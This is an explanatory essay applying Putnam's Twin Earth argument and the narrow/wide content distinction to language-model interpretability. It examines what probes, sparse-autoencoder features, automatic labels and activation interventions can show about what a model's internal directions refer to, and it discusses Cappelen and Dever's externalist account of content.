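# Narrow and Wide Content in the Interpretability of Language Models

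## Twin Earth, narrow content and wide content

The content of a representation is what it is about, or how it describes the world. Philosophers of mind distinguish narrow content, which depends only on the internal states of the person or system that has the representation, from wide content, which depends partly on their environment or history. The distinction grew out of arguments in the 1970s about ordinary words such as "water". It now also matters in interpretability, where researchers look inside language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) and often report that part of a model represents a particular thing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanistic branch of this field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

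Suppose a researcher studies a language model trained on English text from Earth. She finds a "direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity, that is strong whenever the text concerns water. When she strengthens it artificially, the model starts writing about water, so she concludes that the direction represents water. Now suppose a second model is trained on a distant planet, where the rivers and lakes hold a different liquid that looks and tastes just like water and that the inhabitants also call "water". The second model's training text and internal numbers are identical to the first's, so every test the researcher ran gives the same result on both. Yet the people who wrote the second model's text had never encountered water and were writing about the other liquid. If the direction in their model represents that liquid, it is hard to see which of the researcher's measurements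 justified her conclusion that the direction in the first model represents water.

### Putnam's thought experiment

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam invented the distant planet, which he called Twin Earth. He introduced it in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) and returned to it in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). He used it to challenge two assumptions that he found unchallenged in earlier theories of meaning. The first is that knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that the meaning of a word determines its extension, which is the set of things the word is true of. (The extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits.) Philosophers had long known that two terms can have the same extension but different meanings. For example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension if every creature with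 a heart also has a kidney and vice versa. But philosophers thought it obviously impossible for two terms to have the same meaning but different extensions. Putnam argued that no notion of meaning satisfies both assumptions.

Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth and even has people who speak English. But its lakes and oceans contain a liquid with a long and complicated formula, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ, instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell XYZ from water. A crew arriving from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same on both planets. After some chemistry, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

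A modern speaker on Earth believes that water is H₂O and a modern speaker on Twin Earth does not, which could explain the difference in extension. To rule this out, Putnam moves the story back to about 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. He imagines an English speaker on Earth, Oscar₁, and a counterpart on Twin Earth, Oscar₂, who are exact duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Whatever Oscar₁ believes about water, Oscar₂ believes about the stuff he calls "water". Yet Putnam holds that Oscar₁'s word was true of H₂O in 1750, just as it was in 1950, and that Oscar₂'s word was true of XYZ. This is why Putnam says that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". The two men are in the same psychological state but their words have different extensions, so the state alone does not fix the extension.

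One objection is that in 1750 the word "water" may have been looser and covered any clear, drinkable liquid, including XYZ. Putnam replies by looking at how people explain the word by pointing. Someone who points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water" assumes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what other speakers call water. If it turns out to hold gin, he withdraws the explanation. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question that may take any amount of investigation to settle. An Earthling who called a sample of XYZ "water" in 1750 would therefore have been mistaken, though nobody could yet have detected the mistake. On Putnam's account, "water" refers to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around the speaker, and he compares it with words like "I" and "here", which refer to different things depending on who uses them and where.

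In other examples, what a word refers to depends on the speaker's linguistic community. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms and not beeches, because other members of his community could tell them apart. A duplicate of Putnam in a place where people had swapped the two words would mean beeches by "elm".

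### Defining narrow and wide

Putnam was writing about words, and Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended his point to thoughts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* recounts. Oscar₁ believes that water is wet. Oscar₂, who has never seen or talked about water, has a belief that plays the same part in his mental life but is about XYZ.

The usual definitions of narrow and wide content rest on supervenience, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* glosses as no difference of one sort without differences of another sort. The picture on a screen, for instance, supervenes on the pixels because it cannot change unless some pixel does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* defines content as narrow if it supervenes purely on the intrinsic properties of whoever has it, and wide otherwise. Intrinsic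 properties are those that do not depend on the surroundings, such as a penny's shape but not its being in someone's pocket. Exact duplicates therefore share all their narrow content, whatever planet they live on, and any content on which they differ is wide.

Externalism is the view that at least some content is wide, and internalism about a given kind of content is the view that no content of that kind is wide. Many defenders of narrow content take a middle position, on which a single belief has both narrow and wide content. Philosophers have not reached agreement. *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate* (Gertler, 2012) cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers described themselves as externalists.

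### From Oscar to language models

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has turned into numbers. The model is a long calculation on those numbers, and its weights are the constants in that calculation. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the correct token more probable. Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation. At each stage, or layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says this list has over 10,000 numbers in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the company Anthropic released in 2024.

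A direction in activation space is another list of numbers, *d*, of the same length as the activation *a*. The activation's score along the direction is the sum

a · d = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

which is large when the activation "points" the way *d* does. One much-discussed direction in Claude 3 Sonnet scores high on passages and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it the model began to talk obsessively about the bridge. They inferred, Chalmers reports, that the direction corresponds to a concept of the bridge. The "water" direction of the opening example is an imaginary case of the same kind.

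Twin models are defined as two models with identical weights and identical training text, one text written on Earth and the other on Twin Earth. An activation depends only on the weights and the input tokens, so twin models given the same tokens produce the same activations at every layer and the same next-token probabilities. If a researcher adds the same quantity to the same activation in both models, their outputs change in the same way. The records of the two training runs also match, since both models were trained on the same strings in the same order. The models differ in who wrote their training text and in what liquid those writers drank and swam in.

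Twin models avoid a flaw in the original Twin Earth story. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, human bodies consist largely of water, so Oscar₂ cannot be an exact duplicate of Oscar₁. Putnam's examples with trees or metals also avoid this problem. A model's weights are numbers and contain no water, so two models can have exactly the same weights.

A language model that receives only text may still be connected with water through that text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that the strings a model receives have natural histories, which run back through human writers to the things they wrote about, and that these histories may be enough to give the model's words a reference. Chalmers makes a similar point in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). He imagines two physically identical thinkers, one on Earth and one on Twin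 Earth, whose only contact with the world is through language. The one on Earth refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ. He sees no obvious reason why what language models refer to could not depend on the environment in the same way, if they can refer at all.

### Vehicle and content

In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), Williams, a philosopher of cognitive science, distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. Interpretability researchers do not always keep the two apart. The vehicle is the item inside the network that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space. The content is the thing outside the network that the vehicle represents. On a map, the vehicle is the printed lines and the content is the territory.

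Researchers use the term "feature" both for parts of a network and for properties of things in the world. Williams quotes an influential 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues, which says that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", meaning parts of the network. The same paper also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which belong to dogs. A 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly uses the term for properties such as the colour red or a dog snout, though it also describes features as directions in activation space.

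Later definitions have not removed the difficulty. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses of "feature": single neurons, directions, the elements that a sparse autoencoder (a tool for breaking activations into simpler parts) learns, and nodes in a circuit. All four are vehicles, so the disagreement is about which internal items count as features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as "directions in activation space corresponding to interpretable concepts". The first half of this definition refers to a vehicle and the second half to a content, and only the word "corresponding" describes how they are related. It is clearer to use "feature" only for the vehicle and to describe separately what the feature is about.

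Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the question of which contents a model represents from the question of which internal items carry them. They also ask a more basic question, which is what makes a vector represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers call an answer to this question a theory of content. The candidates they mention are the vector's relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vectors, but they leave the question open.

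Twin models share every vehicle, so they can differ only in content. Such a difference requires nothing mysterious outside the network, as Donald Davidson's example of sunburn, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* retells, shows. Sunburn is on the skin, but a patch of damaged skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it. A doctor who examined only the skin could describe the damage in full and still be unable to say whether it was sunburn. Similarly, a direction can be entirely inside a model even though whether it is about water depends on where the model's text came from.

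A weaker use of "represents" does not raise this issue. Landau and Keren (2026) observe in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that engineers commonly use "representation" to mean just an internal encoding that a model can use, with no account of what fixes its content. They find this usage legitimate but object to researchers who move from it to claims about what models represent, in particular those who find that different models organise their inputs in similar ways and conclude that the models are converging on the structure of reality. They argue that similar internal structure does not by itself warrant conclusions about content. Twin models are the limiting case, because their internal structure is identical and, if Putnam is right, their contents still differ.

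### The argument in numbered steps

Put together, these pieces yield an argument about what interpretability can establish:

1. The data for interpretability methods are a model's internal states, together with its inputs and outputs.
2. Twin models share all of these.
3. What the twins share cannot fix a difference in what they refer to.
4. The twins do differ in what they refer to: one refers to H₂O, the other to XYZ.

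Therefore, interpretability methods alone do not establish what a model refers to.

Step 2 holds by stipulation. Step 3 restates the idea of supervenience, since a procedure that receives the same data twice will return the same verdict twice. The verdict "refers to H₂O" is false of the model on Twin Earth, while "refers to some watery liquid" is true of both models but leaves out which liquid each one refers to. Patterns of inference do not help either. As Mandelkern and Linzen point out, people on the two planets draw the same inferences with "water" but refer to different things. The argument shows only that internal facts are not sufficient for reference. They may still matter, since a network with no water direction might well be unable to refer to water.

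Step 1 depends on what a network's history includes. Chalmers lists history among the computational facts from which one might interpret a network, along with its structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and he adds "relevant environmental facts". The twins share a history if that means only the sequence of strings and weight updates, but not if it includes who wrote the strings. The argument does not cover a method with access to that information.

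The argument depends most on step 4, which applies Putnam's verdict about people to machines. Some philosophers reject the verdict itself, and others distrust thought experiments about content. A third objection is that models don't refer to anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends this view. It accepts the externalist claim that reference depends on facts outside the head, but is sceptical that speakers' intentions play no role in fixing it. If this view is right, step 4 is false, because neither twin refers to anything. But the researcher's label, "this represents water", would then be false on both planets if read as a claim about reference.

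Three views of content respond to the argument in different ways. The first holds that causes and training fix content from outside the model. Its defenders accept all four steps and think researchers should fill the gap in step 1 by adding facts about the environment. Cappelen and Dever take a particularly strong position in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), calling it "wrong-headed through and through" to look for reference in internal computational structure. Chalmers considers adding environmental facts an option but notes that, in practice, it is not obvious in advance how to specify the environment, and some of the relevant facts may be unknown.

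Those who hold the second view, that interpretability identifies narrow content and needs nothing more, can accept the conclusion about reference but deny that it matters much. They treat the label "this represents water" as shorthand for something the twins have in common, perhaps "the clear liquid around here". The difference in step 4 is then real but not part of what the label means. Stricter internalists reject step 4 because they do not accept that Putnam's cases show that any content is wide.

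The third view is that content is a gloss, a description that researchers give a computation because it helps them explain what the computation achieves. Its supporters reinterpret step 4. A researcher on Earth finds it useful to describe the direction in terms of water, and her counterpart on Twin Earth finds it useful to describe the same direction in terms of XYZ. The two descriptions differ, but on this view the researchers' measurements have missed no further fact about either model.

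## What probes, features and circuits measure, and where the label "water" comes from

The three views agree on what a researcher measured but disagree about how to interpret it. Most interpretability work relies on training probes, extracting features with sparse autoencoders, or intervening on activations to find out which parts of a model produce a behaviour. With each method, part of the result comes from the model and part from the researcher, who supplies the word "water" as a description of what the model represents.

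### Probes

A probe, as Belinkov (2021) defines it in *Probing Classifiers*, is a classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's internal representations. To build one for water, she would:

1. collect sentences and mark each one 1 if it is about water and 0 if it is not;
2. run each sentence through the model and record the activation at one layer, often at the last token;
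3. fit a logistic regression, which means finding a list of weights *w* and a number *b* (the bias) that turn the activations into probabilities close to her marks;
4. check the fitted probe on sentences that she held back.

For an activation *a*, the probe computes a score s = w · a + b and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies this recipe to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The fitting procedure looks for the weights and bias that minimise

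−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the mark for sentence *i* and pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to a mark of 1. The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong, and the second part discourages large weights.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), and the fitted probe has weights (2, −1, 1) and bias −1. The score is

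2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.0,

and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The probe therefore gives the sentence a 73% chance of being about water.

A researcher on Twin Earth who labels the same sentences in the same way gets the same activations, the same weights and the same 0.73. Both researchers' labelling sheets have a column headed "about water", with the same ones and zeros below it. But the headings are in different languages that happen to look alike, and "water" refers to a different liquid in each. This difference doesn't affect the result, because the fitting procedure uses only the ones and zeros.

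Even a researcher who knew about both planets could not train a probe to detect the difference. Suppose she takes 500 sentences about water from Earth and the same 500 sentences from Twin Earth, and labels the Earth copies 1 and the Twin Earth copies 0. Each sentence now appears twice, with the same activation and opposite labels. Any probe, however powerful, gives both copies the same output, which is right for one and wrong for the other, so its accuracy is exactly 50%.

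Even an ordinary probe's high accuracy may reveal little about the model, because a sufficiently flexible probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave each word a random label and trained probes to predict those labels too. The model cannot have encoded labels that the researchers had just made up, so any success on this control task belongs to the probe. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure:

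selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scored 95% on the real task and 90% on the control would have a selectivity of only 5 points. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best way to solve a control task is to memorise each word's label, which makes it unlike a natural linguistic task. Both sides accept that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe and the labels as well as the model.

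The labels also have to be right. Chalmers points out that training a probe requires someone to know the correct answers in advance. This is possible for the state of a board game but much harder for realistic subjects.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without labelling any sentences. It is a small network that takes in a model's activations and tries to reproduce them from a list of numbers that are mostly zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set out the standard version in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. An encoder turns the activation *x* into a long list *z*, and a decoder turns *z* into a reconstruction *x̂*:

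z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function *f* typically replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and these directions are the features. The corresponding entry of *z* is the strength of that feature in the activation. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise the average, over many activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses, and it pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time. (Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and instead limit how many features can be active.)

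With λ = 0.1, an autoencoder with one feature for each of the three positions could reproduce the earlier activation (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) exactly, using strengths 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. The error would be 0 and the penalty 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14. An autoencoder with a feature in the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) could use that feature alone at strength 1. The squared error would be 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the penalty 0.1, for a total of 0.12. Training minimizes the total, so it favors the second solution, and neither total depends on what the activation is about.

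The researcher still influences the features by choosing which layer to study, which texts to run through the model, how many features to allow and how large to make λ. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, used 500 million tokens of web text and allowed 32 times as many features as there were numbers in an activation, which came to 73,728 features for the small model Gemma-2-2B. After training, these features have index numbers but no names.

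### Who writes the labels

To name a feature, researchers run many texts through the model, pick out those that activate the feature most strongly, and look for what they have in common. There are usually far too many features for people to do this by hand, so a language model reads the examples and writes a short descriptive label. Researchers then score the label by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, stress that such labels are based entirely on a feature's activity in samples of text. The labelling procedure does not check how the feature affects the model's output.

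Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, has an entry for a water feature in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the feature, number 11961 of 24,576, "instances of the word 'water'", and GPT-4o mini labelled it "mentions of water in various contexts". The first label describes a word, while the second could easily describe a liquid. The entry draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the feature is active on about 0.015% of tokens. The entry also lists the output tokens that the feature's direction promotes most. "Water" comes first with a score of 4.36, followed by "waters" with 2.41 and, further down, "wine", "sea" and "freshwater".

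The label about the word is better in this case, because the label about contexts suggests a sensitivity that the feature does not have. The autoencoder works on the activations that enter the model's first layer, before the model has combined information from different tokens, so each activation depends only on the token and its position in the passage. The feature therefore cannot distinguish a glass of water from being in hot water with one's boss, and it cannot detect a passage about a river that does not contain the word "water".

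The labelling instructions can also determine whether a label names a word or a topic. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which studies features of whole passages, instructs its labelling model to describe a general pattern such as a topic or style and not to "search for a trigger token". This is sensible for passage-level features, but a label that followed the instruction would never be "instances of the word 'water'", even if the feature detected only that word.

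The Golden Gate Bridge feature of 2024 came from a much larger autoencoder, with 34 million features, only about 100 of them active at a time. Chalmers reports that just under half of the features seemed interpretable, but notes that Claude did the interpreting. Claude also judged whether a text or picture really showed a bridge, which Chalmers finds "somewhat questionable". Other bridges could activate the feature too. A Twin Earth version of this case needs only a steel bridge just like the one in San Francisco, not unusual chemistry. People there would have written the same sentences about a different bridge, and the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would be the same string on both planets.

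### Interventions and circuits

Labels of this kind describe what makes a feature active. To find out what a feature does, researchers change it and observe the output. In the simplest method, steering, they replace the activation *a* with *a* + *c*·*d*, where *d* is the feature's direction and *c* is a number they choose. Ronge and colleagues, who set *c* in proportion to the feature's current strength, steered a coffee feature in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Amplifying the feature changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. When they suppressed the feature, the model's completion of a sentence about a part of Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil changed from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural".

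Another method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. In a study that Chalmers describes, researchers began with the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model stopped producing "Paris", then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought "Paris" back. Apart from the last step before the output, restoring a middle layer had the largest effect. The researchers could also edit that layer so that the model's output placed the tower in Rome and included advice to fly there to see it. But the edit was fragile, and the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower".

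A probe can establish that information is present in an activation, but not that the model relies on it, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Researchers can test whether the model relies on the information by intervening on the activation. In one experiment Millière and Buckner cite, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. By combining many such tests, researchers can look for a circuit, the part of the network that causes the model's behaviour on a task.

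A researcher looking for a water circuit might give the model the text "After the race she drank a glass of" and record how much more probable "water" is than "wine" as the next token. She would then disable or patch one component after another and keep those that change the result. Her measurements are differences between the probabilities of strings. She supplies the prompt, the pair of tokens to compare, and the description of the behaviour, perhaps "recalling that thirsty people drink water". Even "the model started writing about coffee" is her interpretation of a string of tokens. Her counterpart on Twin Earth would find the same circuit and describe it in the same words, but the word "water" would refer to the liquid on Twin Earth.

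Accounts of circuits often take their vocabulary from feature labels. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand for a project on circuits in two models. The experts had used only 235 different labels. The most common, "plural nouns", covered 101 features, and 82.1% of features shared a label with at least one other. On average, knowing a feature's label left as much uncertainty about which feature it was as a choice among about seven equally likely features. McCann concludes that saying a model uses "a plural-noun feature" should mean only that it uses one of the features with that label. This is a problem about identifying vehicles, though, since many vehicles can have the same content, just as many maps can show the same town.

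### How labels depend on the researcher's data

If the label comes partly from the researcher's texts, different texts might produce a different label for the same vehicle. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The paper starts with neuron 221 in the model's final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated the neuron most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples began with dates and reported events such as the Battle of Britain. Among sentences from novels, the top examples described characters taking things out of coats and briefcases. Anyone who had seen only one of the three collections would have had a clear and plausible label for the neuron.

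To find out how common this was, the researchers used four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was random or contained the strongest examples for some direction. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, in 82% of the sets for 33 directions chosen at random, and in 14% of 29 random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study reports no confidence intervals. With samples this small, the difference between 80% and 82% is not meaningful, but the gap between either figure and 14% is hard to attribute to chance.

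Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the most extreme examples in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Third, some annotators saw patterns more readily than others, with rates ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction. But not every pattern was an illusion, because along some neurons the frequency of a particular word rose or fell steadily in all four collections, and this happened more often than chance would predict.

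Newer studies have found similar instability in automatic labels. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the same feature of Apertus-8B received labels about proper nouns, biographical information, or names and titles, probably depending on which examples the labelling model was given. One of the feature's scores, which compares predicted with actual activations, ranged from −0.47 to +0.53 across five draws.

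A label can also fit the examples it was based on but not other inputs. Ronge and colleagues found a second feature in Llama labeled "references to coffee" that responded to the letters "coff", and so also to "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". In *DECODE* (2026), an expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The automatic label for each feature was accurate, and the expert could see the odd division only by comparing the two.

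Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels by changing the language and script of a text while keeping its meaning. Karne used Serbian because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one into the other without loss. From 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, Karne selected features of the model Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels about content, such as "political leaders". In a late layer, these features failed to activate on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. Using English to select the features somewhat biases the comparison with English, but doesn't affect the comparison between the two scripts. The most likely explanation for the gap between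 scripts is that the training data contained less Serbian in Cyrillic. Karne expects methods that turn whole activations into sentences to have the same problem.

Probes vary in how well they work on new data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for harmful requests reached 99.6% accuracy on the dataset its training examples came from but only 29.5% and 34.2% on two others, perhaps because it had learned superficial patterns of wording. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for a writer's language proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on unfamiliar datasets. Probes for grammaticality did much better in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), where most still worked on kinds of grammatical error absent from their training data, though less accurately. Researchers therefore need to test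 a probe on new data to find out whether it detects something general.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers, erasing what the models had learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomised models and had another language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, they gave that language model passages with certain tokens highlighted and asked whether those tokens activated the feature. Surprisingly, the scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. In a control condition, where a word received a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

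Even in a random network, the word "water" normally produces the same input vector each time, which may be enough for an autoencoder to find a feature for it. The random models' features were mostly active on one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the scores did not reflect this difference. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored clearly higher, and Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. Korznikov and colleagues got a similar result by randomising parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

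A label like "instances of the word 'water'" could therefore score well on a network that has never been trained on text. If reference depends on having been trained on what people wrote about water, that network's states refer to nothing, however well the label scores. This result is closer to the Twin Earth problem than the others because the label can succeed without the training history that might give a model's states their reference.

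Still, none of these experiments is a Twin Earth case. In each one, the researchers discovered the problem through further measurements, using another collection of texts, another script, or a random network. A complete record of neuron 221's activity on every possible sentence would show which of the three labels, if any, was right, but we could have complete records of the twin models and still not know what either one refers to. Someone who thinks that all content is narrow can accept all the dataset results and ask for better data.

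### Four readings of "the model represents water"

A researcher who says that a direction represents water may be making any of four claims.

**The direction tracks the token.** It is active when the text contains the word "water" and inactive otherwise. To test this, a researcher needs passages that use the word in unrelated senses and passages about the liquid that don't use the word. The GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia is a good candidate for such a direction. Twin models share this property because they process the same strings.

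**It tracks a topic in text.** The direction is also active on passages about rain, thirst or plumbing that never use the word. The evidence should cover several collections of text, preferably in several languages, and include random directions for comparison. Ronge and colleagues' first coffee feature meets part of this standard, since it was active on German and Japanese versions of an English passage about coffee. Twins share the property if a topic is a class of texts recognisable from the words alone, but not if "the topic of water" means texts about H₂O in particular, which makes the claim one about reference. The heading "about water" on the labelling sheet could mean either.

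**It has a certain conceptual role.** A representation's conceptual role is its pattern of connections to other representations and to inputs and outputs. A direction with the role of "water" might lead the model from "she fell into the lake" to "her clothes were wet", and from a very cold night to ice on the pond. Only interventions can establish that a direction has this role. If amplifying the direction makes the model talk constantly about water, that reveals only one connection. The researcher also needs to know which inferences fail and which survive when she suppresses the direction. Twins share the whole role if it ends at the model's inputs and outputs, but not if it extends to the lakes themselves.

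**It refers to the liquid.** If Putnam is right, the twins differ in this respect, and evidence for the other three claims cannot reveal the difference. A researcher would need to know who wrote the training text and what liquid they were in contact with. She would also need a theory of content (a metasemantic theory) to explain why those facts matter rather than others.

Definitions of representation in interpretability research do not always separate these claims. Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition by Freiesleben as a working hypothesis. Under this definition, part of a model represents a concept if it is active when instances of the concept appear in the input, and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For a camera-based system, an instance of water in the input could be a picture of a lake, but for a text-only model it can only be a token or a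 topic. The second condition concerns conceptual role. A direction that meets both conditions in one twin also meets them in the other, and the definition does not determine which liquid, if any, the direction refers to.

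## The view that causes and training fix content from outside the model

Probes, features and interventions do not show which liquid, if any, a water direction refers to. People who hold the first of the three views expect this, because they think a model's states get their content partly from outside the model, either from the origins of its training text or from what its training rewarded. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever developed one version of this view by adapting theories of how words refer. Other philosophers borrow the idea of function from biology and hold that an internal state is about whatever it has the function of detecting.

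### Money and credit scores

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* contrasts neural networks with a short program that checks whether 5009 is prime by trying to divide it by every number from 2 to 5008. When the program prints "5009 is a prime number", its code explains why the output means that 5009 is prime, since a prime has no such divisor. A neural network's calculations offer no such explanation of its outputs. Cappelen and Dever think that factors outside the network determine what its outputs mean. They therefore disagree with people who doubt that the outputs have content at all, who suspect that the content is too strange for humans to grasp, or who hope to find it inside the network with better tools.

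They imagine someone trying to find out what makes money valuable by examining dollar bills, krone coins and gold doubloons. She starts with the atoms, moves up to the molecules, and then studies the threads in the paper and the ridges on the coins. She will not find the value at any of these levels, since a dollar bill is valuable only because of how people treat it. They argue that content similarly depends partly on relations to the environment and to society, and they give a version of Putnam's water case as an example.

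Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that a bank uses to assess loan applicants. Lucie applies for a mortgage, gets a score of 550 out of 1,000, and is refused. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 neurons, with about 150,000 connections, and the bank lets Lucie watch her data pass through them. Seeing this doesn't help her understand why 550 is an assessment of her creditworthiness and not of something else. She has to know how the network was trained to understand that. Programmers took millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, and adjusted the network until its scores came close to the assessors'. With other training data, the same starting program could have ended up predicting people's favourite films.

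Cappelen and Dever use the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names to explain how training gives an output its meaning. On this account, an event first attaches a name to something, as when parents name a baby. Other people learn the name and pass it on, each intending to refer to the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Someone late in this chain can refer to Richard Feynman even if she knows only that he was a famous physicist, and an observer could not work out from the contents of her head which man she means.

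SmartCredit has never pointed at anything and has no intentions, so Kripke's account doesn't apply to it without changes. Cappelen and Dever treat pointing and intending as specific to humans and look for a more general pattern. They suggest that training can take the place of the naming event. Programmers label each case "high risk" or "low risk", a scoring function measures how well the network's outputs match the labels, and repeated adjustment ties the output to the property of being high risk.

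This view leaves open which facts about training fix a network's content. Suppose a programmer named Pat labels everyone in the training data who defaulted on a loan as high risk, but mistakenly includes three people, A, B and C, who did not default. If the content of the network's output depends on what the labelled people actually have in common, the output means "high risk, or one of A, B and C", but if it depends on what Pat intended to label, it means "high risk".

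The scoring function can also affect which content a theory assigns. Suppose an applicant is high risk, but the network gives this a probability of only 0.01. The Brier score, which squares the error, gives a penalty of (1 − 0.01)² = 0.980. If the network had given a probability of 0.001, the penalty would have been 0.998, which is hardly any worse. The log-loss score takes the negative logarithm of the probability, so in base 10 the penalty goes from 2 to 3. Now suppose the network is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators. A theory that links content to the simplest property with a good Brier score might imply that the output means "high risk", while one that uses log-loss might imply that it means "high risk or a bitcoin speculator".

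Cappelen and Dever choose between such theories by adapting a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. They prefer the theory on which a system's users gain the most knowledge from it. The answer then depends partly on the bank's circumstances, such as how many of its applicants are speculators and whether it would lend to them anyway.

This principle easily distinguishes twin models. A user on Earth who reads that water expands when it freezes learns something about H₂O, and a user on Twin Earth who reads the same sentence learns something about XYZ. But a model's users and its history can connect it to different liquids. Cappelen and Dever describe a network that learns to recognise ducks on a computer in Oslo and is then emailed to Austin. They leave open whether the copy's outputs are also about ducks. If someone sent Earth's language model to Twin Earth, its history would connect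 it to H₂O, but the people asking it questions would want to know about XYZ.

### Reference inherited through text

A language model has nobody like Pat to label its cases. For most of its training, the label is the next token of the text. Taken literally, Cappelen and Dever's proposal would anchor the model's outputs to tokens, and it would need a further step to connect the token "water" to the liquid.

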